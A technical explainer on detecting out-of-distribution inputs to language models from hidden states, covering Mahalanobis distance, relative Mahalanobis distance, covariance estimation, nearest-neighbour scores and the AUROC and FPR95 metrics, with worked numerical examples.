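# Mahalanobis and Nearest-Neighbour Scores on Hidden States for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Language Models

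## Out-of-distribution detection and the terms it uses

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike the data it learned from. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They took PEGASUS, a neural network that writes summaries, and trained it further on BBC news articles paired with short summaries. They then gave it articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For a story about a man fleeing police in Kansas City and another about a man in Dorset who found a skull-shaped crisp, the model produced the same fluent but useless summary, "All images are copyrighted". Neither story is hard to summarise, but both came from a different publisher than the articles used in the further training.

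A detector can catch such failures by using the long lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it reads an article. It compares these lists with the ones the model computed on BBC articles, and flags the new article as unfamiliar if they are far apart.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

In statistics, a distribution specifies how likely each possible example is. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, write P for the distribution that supplied a network's training data and Q for a different one. An example from P is in-distribution, an example from Q is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the detector has to tell which it is from the example alone. Nobody can write down P for news articles, so a collection of examples, called the reference set, stands in for it. "In-distribution" then means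 drawn from the same source as the reference set. For the summariser, the reference set is a collection of BBC articles.

A text is therefore OOD only relative to a reference distribution. For example, a CNN article is OOD relative to BBC articles but in-distribution relative to other CNN articles. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen both, which makes it hard to say what is OOD for that model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary blurry for this reason.

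Someone has to choose the reference set, such as the questions a hospital's chatbot is meant to answer, and "unfamiliar" means unlike those. Training on broad data does not entirely remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a large model's training text stops at some date while the world keeps changing.

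In their survey, Lang and colleagues formally define OOD examples by label, as those that belong to none of the K categories a classifier has learned. They call this semantic shift and separate it from non-semantic shift, where the domain or style changes but the categories stay the same. The label-based definition suits a program that sorts messages by what the customer wants. A summariser has no list of categories, so the workable definition for text generators is the one based on the text's source.

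Several related terms have nearly the same meaning. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find that researchers often use them interchangeably. The most useful distinction is that anomaly detection allows some abnormal examples in the reference set, whereas the other fields assume it has none.

OOD data is called near if it closely resembles the reference set and far if it hardly resembles it. If the reference set is BBC news, another publisher's news is near OOD and chat logs are far OOD. To check this division, Ren and colleagues divided the number of distinct words that a test collection shares with the BBC training articles by the number that occur in either. The result was 32.4% for BBC articles outside the training set, 31.1% for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and 10.4% for a collection of chat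 dialogues.

There is no agreed border between near and far OOD data. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which deals with photographs, gives dog and wolf as a near pair. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a toolkit for building text classifiers, uses four grades, from held-out classes in the same broad category to synthetic gibberish. Near OOD data is usually harder to detect. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a model to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, then used its confidence to detect text from other sources. On a scale where random guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100, they reached 80 for tweets but only 61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. A detector's score therefore means little unless we know which in-distribution and OOD data it was tested on.

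### Hidden states and the four-step procedure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that the network computes for a token at a given layer. In the translation model that Ren and colleagues trained, each vector holds 512 numbers, so every token becomes a point in 512-dimensional space. They averaged the final-layer vectors of a text's tokens to get a single point for the whole text.

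The detectors differ in their formulas and share one procedure:

1. Run the reference set through the model. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 BBC articles for the summariser.
2. Keep the hidden states, or a summary of them. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the states themselves, while a Mahalanobis detector needs only their mean and a description of how they spread around it.
3. Run the new input through the same model and compute a score from where its hidden state lies relative to the reference states. Any score of this kind is a distance score, and a higher value means a less familiar input.
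4. Compare the score with a threshold, and flag the input if the score is higher.

The model's weights don't change, and the first two steps happen only once. After that, each input needs little extra computation because the model already computes the hidden states.

The detector flags an input x when s(x) > τ, where s is the score and τ is the threshold. Some papers, including *Vision Also You Need*, score similarity instead of distance and flag low values, so one needs to check the direction of the score before comparing figures.

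A common way to choose τ is to score familiar examples that were not used in steps 1 and 2, then pick the value that 95% of the scores fall below. This requires no unfamiliar data. It fixes how often the detector will wrongly flag a familiar input, but not how many unfamiliar inputs it will miss.

### AUROC, FPR95 and false alarms

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD example scores as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution BBC articles score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD chat logs score 3 and 5. The chat log scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a chat log and an article, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1.0. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more familiar than in-distribution ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold,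 which makes it convenient for comparing scores but less informative about a detector in use, which needs one.

FPR95 (FPR stands for "false positive rate") is the share of OOD examples that the detector accepts as in-distribution when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution examples, so lower is better. The name can mislead because papers differ on which class is positive. Liang and colleagues count in-distribution examples as positives, so a false positive is an OOD example that the detector accepts, whereas Ren and colleagues count OOD examples as positives. This choice does not affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, provided one reverses the sign of the score along with the labels.

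AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In one of the image experiments that Liang and colleagues ran, the older method they compared against had an AUROC of 0.953, which sounds excellent, but its FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning it accepted more than a third of the out-of-distribution images. Their own method raised the AUROC to 0.991, which looks like a modest gain, but cut the FPR95 to 4.3%.

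Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures how many false alarms a deployed detector will raise. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs wrongly flags the other 5%, or 50,000 in every million. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar inputs arrive along with that million, and the detector has an FPR95 of 10%. It catches 900 of them and misses 100, so it flags 50,900 inputs in total, of which fewer than 2% are unfamiliar. A stricter standard for raising the alarm would flag fewer inputs but miss more unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, as familiar inputs presumably do in most deployments.

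### Output probabilities and "likelihood-free" scores

The type of model determines whether a detector can use the model's own confidence. A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "complaint" or "refund request". A token-by-token generator writes text by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. A continuous-embedding generator produces vectors and then converts them into tokens.

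The classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the token-by-token generator outputs one for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The likelihood of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the generator chose. This is usually summarised as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For example, a text whose tokens each had probability one half has a perplexity of 2. A continuous-embedding generator has no finite list of alternatives when it produces a vector, so it outputs no class or token probabilities at that point, and the natural thing to try is a score that doesn't need them.

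Such a score can be useful even where probabilities exist, because they can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Ren and colleagues found that perplexity was a poor guide to whether an article came from a new source.

"Likelihood-free" here means computed without the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs. The detector may still fit a probability density of its own to the hidden states, and Mahalanobis distance in effect does so. Ren and colleagues show that it equals, up to a constant and a factor of one half, the negative log-likelihood of the hidden state under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution fitted to the reference states. The detector also needs a reference set and access to the model's hidden states, which a service that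 returns only text does not provide.

The score does not use the model's output, so the same calculation should apply whatever form the output takes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance inside robot-control models that output continuous movements. This is some evidence that the calculation carries over to continuous outputs, though robot movements are very different from text.

### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs and harmful requests

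A distance score measures how unfamiliar an input is. People often want to know instead whether the output is wrong or the request is harmful, and these questions are easy to confuse.

Unfamiliar inputs do not always produce wrong outputs. The summariser that failed on the Kansas City story also received, from the same unfamiliar collection, an article about a student who left his headlights on all day and found a stranger's kind note on his car. It summarised that article well, and human raters gave the summary 0.8, compared with 0.2 for each of the copyright lines. Models also make errors on familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it misjudged 11.9% of new reviews from the same source as its training data. They therefore treat error detection and OOD detection as separate problems. The difference can be large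 for text generators. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's unsupported claims need not look unusual in its hidden states, since the model itself generated them.

Some researchers deliberately use out-of-distribution detection to find harmful prompts, although a prompt can be unusual without being harmful. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fit a detector to safe prompts only and treat whatever deviates from them as a potential threat. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) starts from the same idea. This approach is appealing because nobody has to list every kind of harm in advance. Ganguly and colleagues report leading results on 18 benchmarks, with a detector fitted to English that carried over to more than 14 languages.

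However, the method depends heavily on the choice of reference set. Distance from a set of safe prompts may track harm if harmful prompts are far from that set. Distance from an ordinary training corpus doesn't track harm in this way, because the corpus may contain a lot of harmful text. A dangerous request in everyday wording could be close to the corpus, and a harmless question on an obscure subject could be far from it. So a method that detects harmful prompts well may not detect unfamiliar ones well, and vice versa.

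### From image classifiers to text generators

Salehi and colleagues trace interest in outliers to 1969, long before modern neural networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested detection from output probabilities on images, text and speech in 2016, but distance scores on hidden states came into use with image classifiers. The landmark method, published by Kimin Lee and colleagues in 2018, measures the Mahalanobis distance from an image's hidden state to the nearest class of training images. Between about 2020 and 2022 the work spread to text classifiers, most of them built on BERT, a network that reads text but doesn't generate it. Lang and colleagues credit a 2020 comparison with showing that such pre-trained networks detected OOD text best, while older architectures often did worse than chance. Work on text generators followed from 2022, when Ren and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to summarisers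 and translators with separate components for reading and writing. Most current chatbots have a decoder-only design, which uses a single component for both. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* is among the recent attempts to detect unfamiliar inputs from the internal states of decoder-only models.

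## Mahalanobis distance on hidden states

Mahalanobis distance (MD) measures how far a hidden state lies from the mean of the reference states, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the reference states vary little. For example, if the reference states come from BBC articles, a new article that deviates by a few units is normal in a direction where BBC articles differ widely, but unusual in one where they hardly differ.

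### From reference states to a score

Write z for the hidden state of the new input, a vector of d numbers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the reference states to get their mean, μ.
2. Compute their covariance matrix, Σ, which is the average of (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ over all reference states zᵢ. This d-by-d table holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
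3. Invert the matrix to get Σ⁻¹.
4. Compute MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The result is a squared distance. Some papers, including *XOOD* (2022), which deals with images, take the square root. This doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

Suppose the reference states have mean zero, variance 4 along the first coordinate, variance 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between the two. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean. Inverting a diagonal matrix inverts each diagonal entry, so (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1 and (0, 2) scores 2²/0.25 = 16. These scores correspond to distances of one and four standard deviations from the mean.

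The off-diagonal entries matter when coordinates are correlated. Suppose instead that both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then (1, 1) scores about 1.05 and (1, −1) scores 20. Every coordinate of both points is one standard deviation from its mean, but (1, −1) scores higher because its combination of values is unusual for coordinates that tend to rise and fall together.

MD is the same as ordinary squared distance in a rescaled space. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the rescaling as a whitening transform, after which the reference states have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. In the first example, whitening moves (2, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 2) to (0, 4), whose squared lengths are 1 and 16. Where coordinates are correlated, one first rotates the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions along which the reference states vary without correlation.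 If λᵢ is the variance along direction i and lᵢ is the new state's deviation along it, then

MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d.

So the score is a sum of d separate contributions, and much of what follows depends on which of them carry information.

The link between MD and a Gaussian likelihood, mentioned earlier, follows from the formula for the density p of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ:

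−log p(z) = ½ MD(z) + ½ log |Σ| + (d/2) log 2π,

where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix. Only the first term depends on z, so ranking inputs by MD is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian. In the first example the scores of 1 and 16 differ by 15, half of that is 7.5, and (2, 0) is therefore e^7.5, or about 1,800 times, as probable as (0, 2).

### One mean for each class

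A classifier tends to gather the hidden states of each class into a cluster of their own. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore computed a separate mean μ_c for every class c and a single covariance Σ for all of them, using each training example's deviation from the mean of its own class. Their score is the distance to the nearest class:

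the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

A practical reason for sharing the covariance matrix across classes is that estimating a separate one for each class takes much more data. CLINC150, a common test set of requests to a digital assistant, has 150 classes with about 100 training examples each, far too few to estimate a 768-by-768 matrix for every class.

Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical reason. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class in terms of the squared MD from z to the class mean. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z in this squared distance is the same for every class, so it cancels and leaves an expression linear in z. The softmax layer that produces a neural classifier's output probabilities has the same form, so Lee and colleagues suggest that the classifier's hidden states might be Gaussian with a shared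 covariance. The inference is weak, because other distributions give the same formula. Their experiments provide better support, since assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean by MD was as accurate as using the softmax layer.

The detection results of Lee and colleagues are famous, but they depend partly on two additions to plain MD. Lee and colleagues combined the scores of several layers, and they shifted each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) had to recognise photographs of house numbers as OOD. The highest softmax probability gave an AUROC of 0.899, plain MD gave 0.939, and the earlier method of Liang and colleagues gave 0.967. MD with both additions gave the best result, 0.991. Shifting the input suits pixels, which can change by small amounts, better than words. *Revisiting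 Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied the plain nearest-class distance to text classifiers, where it beat the alternatives tried.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, accepted the results but doubted the explanation. They call the shared covariance implausible because a softmax classifier tends to spread each class's hidden states outwards from the origin in a different direction. They then ignored the class labels and fitted one Gaussian to all the training states. The AUROC on the same test of CIFAR-10 against house numbers was again 0.939, so plain MD's success there didn't depend on the distance to a particular class.

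### Scoring a text generator

Text generators have no classes, so Ren and colleagues (2022) replaced the class Gaussians with one Gaussian for inputs and another for outputs. They fitted the input Gaussian to the averaged hidden states of a summarisation model's encoder, and the output Gaussian to those of its decoder.

They fitted the output Gaussian to the decoder's hidden states on the human-written summaries from the training data. The output score measures how far the states behind a generated summary lie from the states behind real BBC summaries. A summary such as "All images are copyrighted" could get a high output score even if the article itself looked ordinary. The input score has the advantage of being available before the model generates any text.

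However, a single Gaussian describes a varied collection only crudely. Suppose half the reference states lie near −10 along some direction and half near +10, with a variance of 1 within each group. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 101. An input at 0, where there are no reference states, scores 0, while one in the middle of either group scores about 1.

### Why near-OOD inputs are hard to detect

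MD adds up contributions from every direction, and in a large hidden state most of that sum can be noise. If the reference states are Gaussian, each coordinate of a familiar state has a standard normal distribution after whitening, so its square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Familiar inputs therefore score d on average, with a standard deviation of √(2d). At d = 1024, the average is 1,024 and the standard deviation is about 45.

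If OOD inputs are shifted by 5 standard deviations along one direction and are ordinary along the other 1,023, the shift adds 25 on average to a score whose standard deviation on familiar inputs is about 45. A detector that used only the shifted direction would have an AUROC above 0.999, but summing over all 1,024 directions lowers it to about 0.65. Far-OOD inputs are easier to detect if they deviate in many directions at once. A shift of one standard deviation along every direction adds 1,024 on average, which is more than 22 times the standard deviation of the familiar scores.

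Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this dilution with a simulation in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They drew two classes of points in 1,024 dimensions, centred at −1 and +1 along the first dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The OOD points were centred at −3 and +3 along the same dimension, 8 standard deviations from the nearest class centre. All other dimensions contained only noise. MD detected the OOD points with an AUROC of 0.831. The argument above predicts 0.83, so dilution accounts for essentially the whole failure.

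They found a similar pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, with CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. The OOD images had clearly larger distances than the CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most variance, but the two groups looked alike along the rest. Summing over all directions gave an AUROC of only about 0.75. The single class-free Gaussian, which did so well on house numbers, reached 0.529 here, barely better than guessing.

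This seems to contradict another result from Kamoi and Kobayashi. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, they split the 512 directions into the 9 with the most variance and the other 503. The 9 were enough to classify images as accurately as the full hidden state but detected OOD images with an AUROC of only 0.88, while the other 503 were nearly useless for classification but reached 0.94. The kind of OOD data probably explains the discrepancy. House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in ways that don't help classify those photographs, so the difference shows up in directions where familiar images barely vary. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same sort of photograph and differ mainly in what they depict, which the high-variance directions encode.

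The best directions to keep also depend on the network, so no general rule about which to discard is safe. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared many image networks and found that some needed only a few high-variance directions for good detection, while others needed almost all of them. One network detected OOD images best when they kept mainly the low-variance directions.

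### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues (2021) kept all the directions and subtracted the part of the score that says nothing specific about the reference set. They fitted a second, background Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and defined relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) as

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z),

where MD₀ is the distance under the background Gaussian. With several classes, the score is the smallest class distance minus MD₀.

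The idea comes from likelihood ratios. A rare word makes a text improbable under almost any model, so a low probability alone is poor evidence that the text came from a different source. It is more informative to ask how much more probable the text is under a model of the familiar source than under a model of text in general. Write p for the reference density and p₀ for the background density. Subtracting one Gaussian log-density from the other cancels the (d/2) log 2π terms and leaves

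log p(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ RMD(z) + ½ (log |Σ₀| − log |Σ|).

The last bracket doesn't depend on z, so RMD ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does.

Suppose the background in the two-dimensional example has mean zero and variance 4 in both directions. Both points then have a background distance of 2²/4 = 1. The RMD of (2, 0) is 1 − 1 = 0, and that of (0, 2) is 16 − 1 = 15. The reference states vary as much as the background along the first direction, so that direction's contributions to the two distances cancel for every input. Only the second direction, where the reference states vary less than the background, affects the score.

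The same cancellation fixes the problem in the 1,024-dimensional simulation. For any point, the 1,023 uninformative dimensions add nearly the same random amount to both distances, so subtraction removes it. The difference averages about 0 for familiar points and, I estimate from the variances, about 56 for OOD points.

With RMD, Ren and colleagues (2021) separated the two groups perfectly.

Subtracting the background distance can make an input look familiar when it fits neither the reference set nor the background. The point (20, 0) is ten standard deviations from the reference mean and has an MD of 100, but its background distance is also 100, so its RMD is 0. If the background varied less than the reference set along that direction, the RMD would be negative and would keep falling as the input moved further away. This happens because RMD measures only how much better an input fits the reference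 set than the background.

The two densities are equal when RMD is log |Σ₀| − log |Σ|, which is log 16, or about 2.8, in the two-dimensional example. Zero is therefore not generally the point of equal density, although Ren and colleagues (2022) read negative scores as signs that an input is relatively in-distribution and positive scores as signs that it is OOD. Setting the threshold on held-out familiar examples avoids this issue.

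The data used to fit the background Gaussian depends on the model. For a classifier, Ren and colleagues (2021) fitted it to the same training states, ignoring the class labels, so they needed no further data. This can't work for a generator with a single reference Gaussian, because the two Gaussians would be identical and every input would score 0. Ren and colleagues (2022) instead used C4, a large collection of English web pages, as the background data for the summariser, and ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web, for the translator. They fitted the background output Gaussian to the model's own outputs on this data, so they didn't need human-written summaries of web pages, and the background included the kind of poor output the model produces on unfamiliar text.

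RMD helps most when the hidden states contain a lot of variation unrelated to the task. It raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.531 to 0.690 on a benchmark of bacterial DNA. During training on the DNA benchmark, MD fell from 0.662 to 0.531 while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, whereas RMD improved along with the classifier. After fine-tuning a large pre-trained image network on CIFAR-100, however, Ren and colleagues (2021) found that MD did slightly better than RMD (0.944 against 0.931). They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the irrelevant variation and leaves RMD little to subtract. Janiak and colleagues found the same tendency across many more image networks, where RMD helped most if the network had not been fine-tuned on the reference data.

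### The link to logistic regression

Given a reference set and a background set, one could also train a classifier to tell them apart, labelling reference examples 0 and background examples 1. Ren and colleagues (2022) show how this relates to RMD. If both groups are Gaussian and equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that z belongs to the background as ½ RMD(z) plus a constant. If the two covariances are also equal, the quadratic terms cancel and the log-odds become β·z + β₀, as in logistic regression.

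When the covariances differ, RMD and logistic regression can behave very differently. In the two-dimensional example, the reference set and the background have the same mean, so no straight line separates them and logistic regression learns nothing useful. RMD still gives (2, 0) a score of 0 and (0, 2) a score of 15. However, logistic regression doesn't assume that the states are Gaussian, and it requires estimating only d + 1 parameters instead of two covariance matrices.

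### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix in d dimensions contains d(d + 1)/2 distinct numbers, or 295,296 for the 768-dimensional states of a standard BERT-type network. A set of n reference examples can vary in at most n − 1 directions. If n − 1 is less than d, the matrix is singular and has no inverse. Even with slightly more examples than dimensions, the matrix may be so close to singular that its inverse is numerically unstable, as *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) points out.

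The problem can persist even with plenty of data. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) reports that the smallest variances in the hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related network, are around 10⁻¹². In a direction with that variance, a deviation of one millionth is a full standard deviation.

Too few examples also distort the threshold. The reference states' own scores average exactly d, because the covariance is computed from those same states. For Gaussian data, the scores of new familiar inputs average roughly d × n/(n − d). With n = 2,048 examples in d = 1,024 dimensions, that average is about 2,050 instead of 1,024, so a threshold chosen from the reference states' own scores would flag practically every input. With the translator's 100,000 examples in 512 dimensions, the average is only about half a percent above d.

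A common workaround for a singular covariance matrix is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and gives all other directions a weight of zero. But a new input can then deviate any distance along the zero-weight directions without raising its score. According to *Igeood* (2022), the method of Lee and colleagues often needs the pseudo-inverse.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much detection suffers when the covariance is estimated from too few examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise 12 kinds of user request from five examples of each. With a covariance computed from those 60 examples, the AUROC was 0.850 and the FPR95 was 75%. With the same fine-tuned network and a covariance computed from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC was 0.989 and the FPR95 was 5%, so the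 earlier errors came mostly from the covariance estimate rather than the hidden states. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, well below the 768 dimensions of the hidden states, so the method can still work when the covariance matrix is singular.

Nobody with five examples per class has 30,000 to spare, so they also tried better estimates from the small sample. Shrinkage blends the measured covariance with a matrix that has the same average variance in every direction:

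(1 − α)Σ + α v I,

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. Every direction then has some variance, and the inverse exists. In the two-dimensional example, α = 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to about 3.81 and 0.44, and the scores from 1 and 16 to about 1.05 and 9.1. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes a suitable α from the data. The table gives the AUROC of each estimate with five examples per class.

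| Covariance estimate | 12 classes (60 examples) | 3 classes (15 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured covariance, pseudo-inverse | 0.851 | 0.714 |
| Variances only, all correlations set to zero | 0.939 | 0.948 |
| Shrinkage with α = 0.1 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.943 | 0.949 |

Using the classifier's highest output probability instead of hidden states scored 0.921 and 0.930, better than uncorrected MD. The three corrections scored about the same. With 1,500 examples from CLINC150, shrinkage and the uncorrected estimate both scored 0.961.

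Stronger shrinkage makes MD more like ordinary distance, and *XOOD* notes the same effect for the similar method of adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *ReMaD* instead drops the low-variance directions entirely, arguing that MD magnifies the noise in them. That is reasonable if they contain only noise, but Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of their OOD signal there. Shrinkage also can't fix every problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) discusses the case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ mainly along high-variance directions, so dividing by the variance suppresses the difference MD is meant to detect.

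### Unfamiliar examples in the reference set

The usual mean and covariance give every reference example the same weight, so a few outliers can distort them badly. If 1% of the reference states in the two-dimensional example lie 10 units from the mean along the second direction, half on each side, the variance in that direction rises from 0.25 to about 1.25, and the score of (0, 2) drops from 16 to 3.2. To limit this effect, *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* first reduces the number of dimensions and then uses the Minimum Covariance Determinant, which fits the covariance to the most tightly grouped subset of the examples.

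Contamination is more drastic when the reference set contains the data that the detector should flag. *Decodable but Not Detectable* gives an example from a text classifier, using a Mahalanobis detector fitted to measurements of how the network responds to small changes in its input. The detector scored 0.326, well below chance, when its reference set included a class labelled "OOD" for the test. It scored 0.911 when the researchers removed that class from training. The benchmark's labels caused the low score, because they marked the class as OOD when the detector had correctly treated it as familiar.

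Wrong class labels seem to do less harm. Lee and colleagues gave random labels to some of their training images and found that MD still detected OOD images well. This makes sense because a mislabelled image is still in-distribution, so its hidden state stays within the overall spread of the reference states.

### Relative distance as the odds of a new class

RMD assumes that all classes share a covariance. Linderman, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, relax this assumption by treating detection as a question about clusters. Their starting point is the Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model in which the number of clusters isn't fixed and a new data point always has some chance of belonging to a cluster nobody has seen before. The odds that z belongs to a known class rather than a new one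 are

[N₁ p(z | class 1) + … + N_K p(z | class K)] / [α p(z)],

where N_k is the number of training examples in class k, p(z) is the density of z before one knows anything about its cluster, and α now sets how readily the model expects new clusters.

This is again a ratio between class densities and a background density. Linderman and colleagues prove that the log-odds nearly match RMD, after a change of sign and scale, if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, each class has many examples, and the class means are spread widely compared with the variation inside each class. The main remaining difference is that the mixture model sums the evidence from all classes, while RMD uses only the best-fitting one. On image benchmarks the two gave almost identical AUROCs.

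This view is useful because it makes the shared covariance one option among several. Linderman and colleagues give each class its own covariance but link the estimates through a common prior, so that the estimate for a class with few examples also draws on data from the other classes. The data determine how strongly the estimates are linked. They tried full covariance matrices, diagonal matrices, and a "coupled" diagonal version that adds an overall scale for each class, because classes that vary more than average in one dimension tend to do so in others.

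In two-dimensional simulations, the approach clearly beat RMD when the classes had very different shapes and only 20 examples each. With many examples per class, estimating each covariance separately worked about as well. The gains on real images were small. On CIFAR-10, full matrices raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.898 to 0.906. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the coupled version raised it from 0.800 to 0.810 but lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 0.926 to 0.907. Full matrices overfitted badly on ImageNet, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.707. On CIFAR-100, no version beat RMD by more than a rounding error, whereas switching from MD to RMD had raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.589 to 0.802.

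These experiments all used images with class labels. A text generator's reference set has no labelled groups, so it has no separate covariances to tie together unless someone first groups the texts, for instance by topic.

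## Nearest-neighbour distance and other density models

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the distance from a new hidden state to its k-th closest reference state. The score doesn't require grouping the reference texts, and it needs no class labels, mean or covariance matrix. It also doesn't assume that the reference states form any particular shape.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) argued for using nearest-neighbour distance on image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They did so partly because a statistical test on their networks rejected the assumption behind Mahalanobis distance (MD) that the hidden states of each class follow a normal distribution.

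### Computing the kNN score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the reference set through the network and take each example's hidden state from the layer just before the output.
2. Divide each state by its length, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1, and store them.
3. Normalise the new input's state z in the same way, and compute its distance to every stored state.
4. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take the k-th, written r_k(z).
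5. Flag the input if r_k(z) exceeds the threshold.

With nearest-neighbour distance, it is especially important to set the threshold on familiar examples outside the stored set, because each stored state is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

The squared distance between two states on the unit sphere is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Ranking neighbours by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity, which many text-search systems use.

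### What normalisation discards

Normalisation keeps a state's direction and discards its length. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the detector can no longer distinguish them.

Sun and colleagues found that normalising the states was essential, and that it lowered the FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. It helped because familiar images tended to produce longer states than unfamiliar ones, and long states can be far apart even when their directions are fairly similar.

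Suppose a familiar image has a state of length 10, and its k-th neighbour, also of length 10, lies at an angle of 60 degrees to it. The distance between them is 10. An unfamiliar image has a state of length 4, at 70 degrees to a k-th neighbour of length 10. That distance is 9.4, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar even though its direction is more unusual. After the states are normalised to length 1, the distances are 1.00 for the familiar image and 1.15 for the unfamiliar one, which is the correct order.

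In these networks, unfamiliar images had shorter state vectors, so length helped to identify them. Normalising the vectors removes this information to make distances comparable. Detection would be worse with normalisation in a model whose unfamiliar inputs differed mainly in the length of their state vectors.

### Why the score ranks inputs by density

The kNN score estimates how densely the reference states are packed around a point, without using an explicit probability model. Let p(z) be the density at z. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r around z has volume V r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the density hardly changes inside the ball, a random reference state falls inside it with probability of about p(z) V r^d, so the ball contains about n p(z) V r^d of the n reference states.

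The ball that just reaches the k-th neighbour contains k states. Setting the expected number equal to k gives

p(z) ≈ k / (n V r_k(z)^d),

and taking logarithms gives

log p(z) ≈ log(k / (nV)) − d log r_k(z).

The first term is the same for every input, so a larger distance always means a lower estimated density, and the two rank inputs identically. Doubling the distance lowers the log-density by d ln 2, which is about 1.4 in two dimensions (a quarter of the original density) and about 355 in 512 dimensions. After normalisation the states lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer, so d − 1 replaces d.

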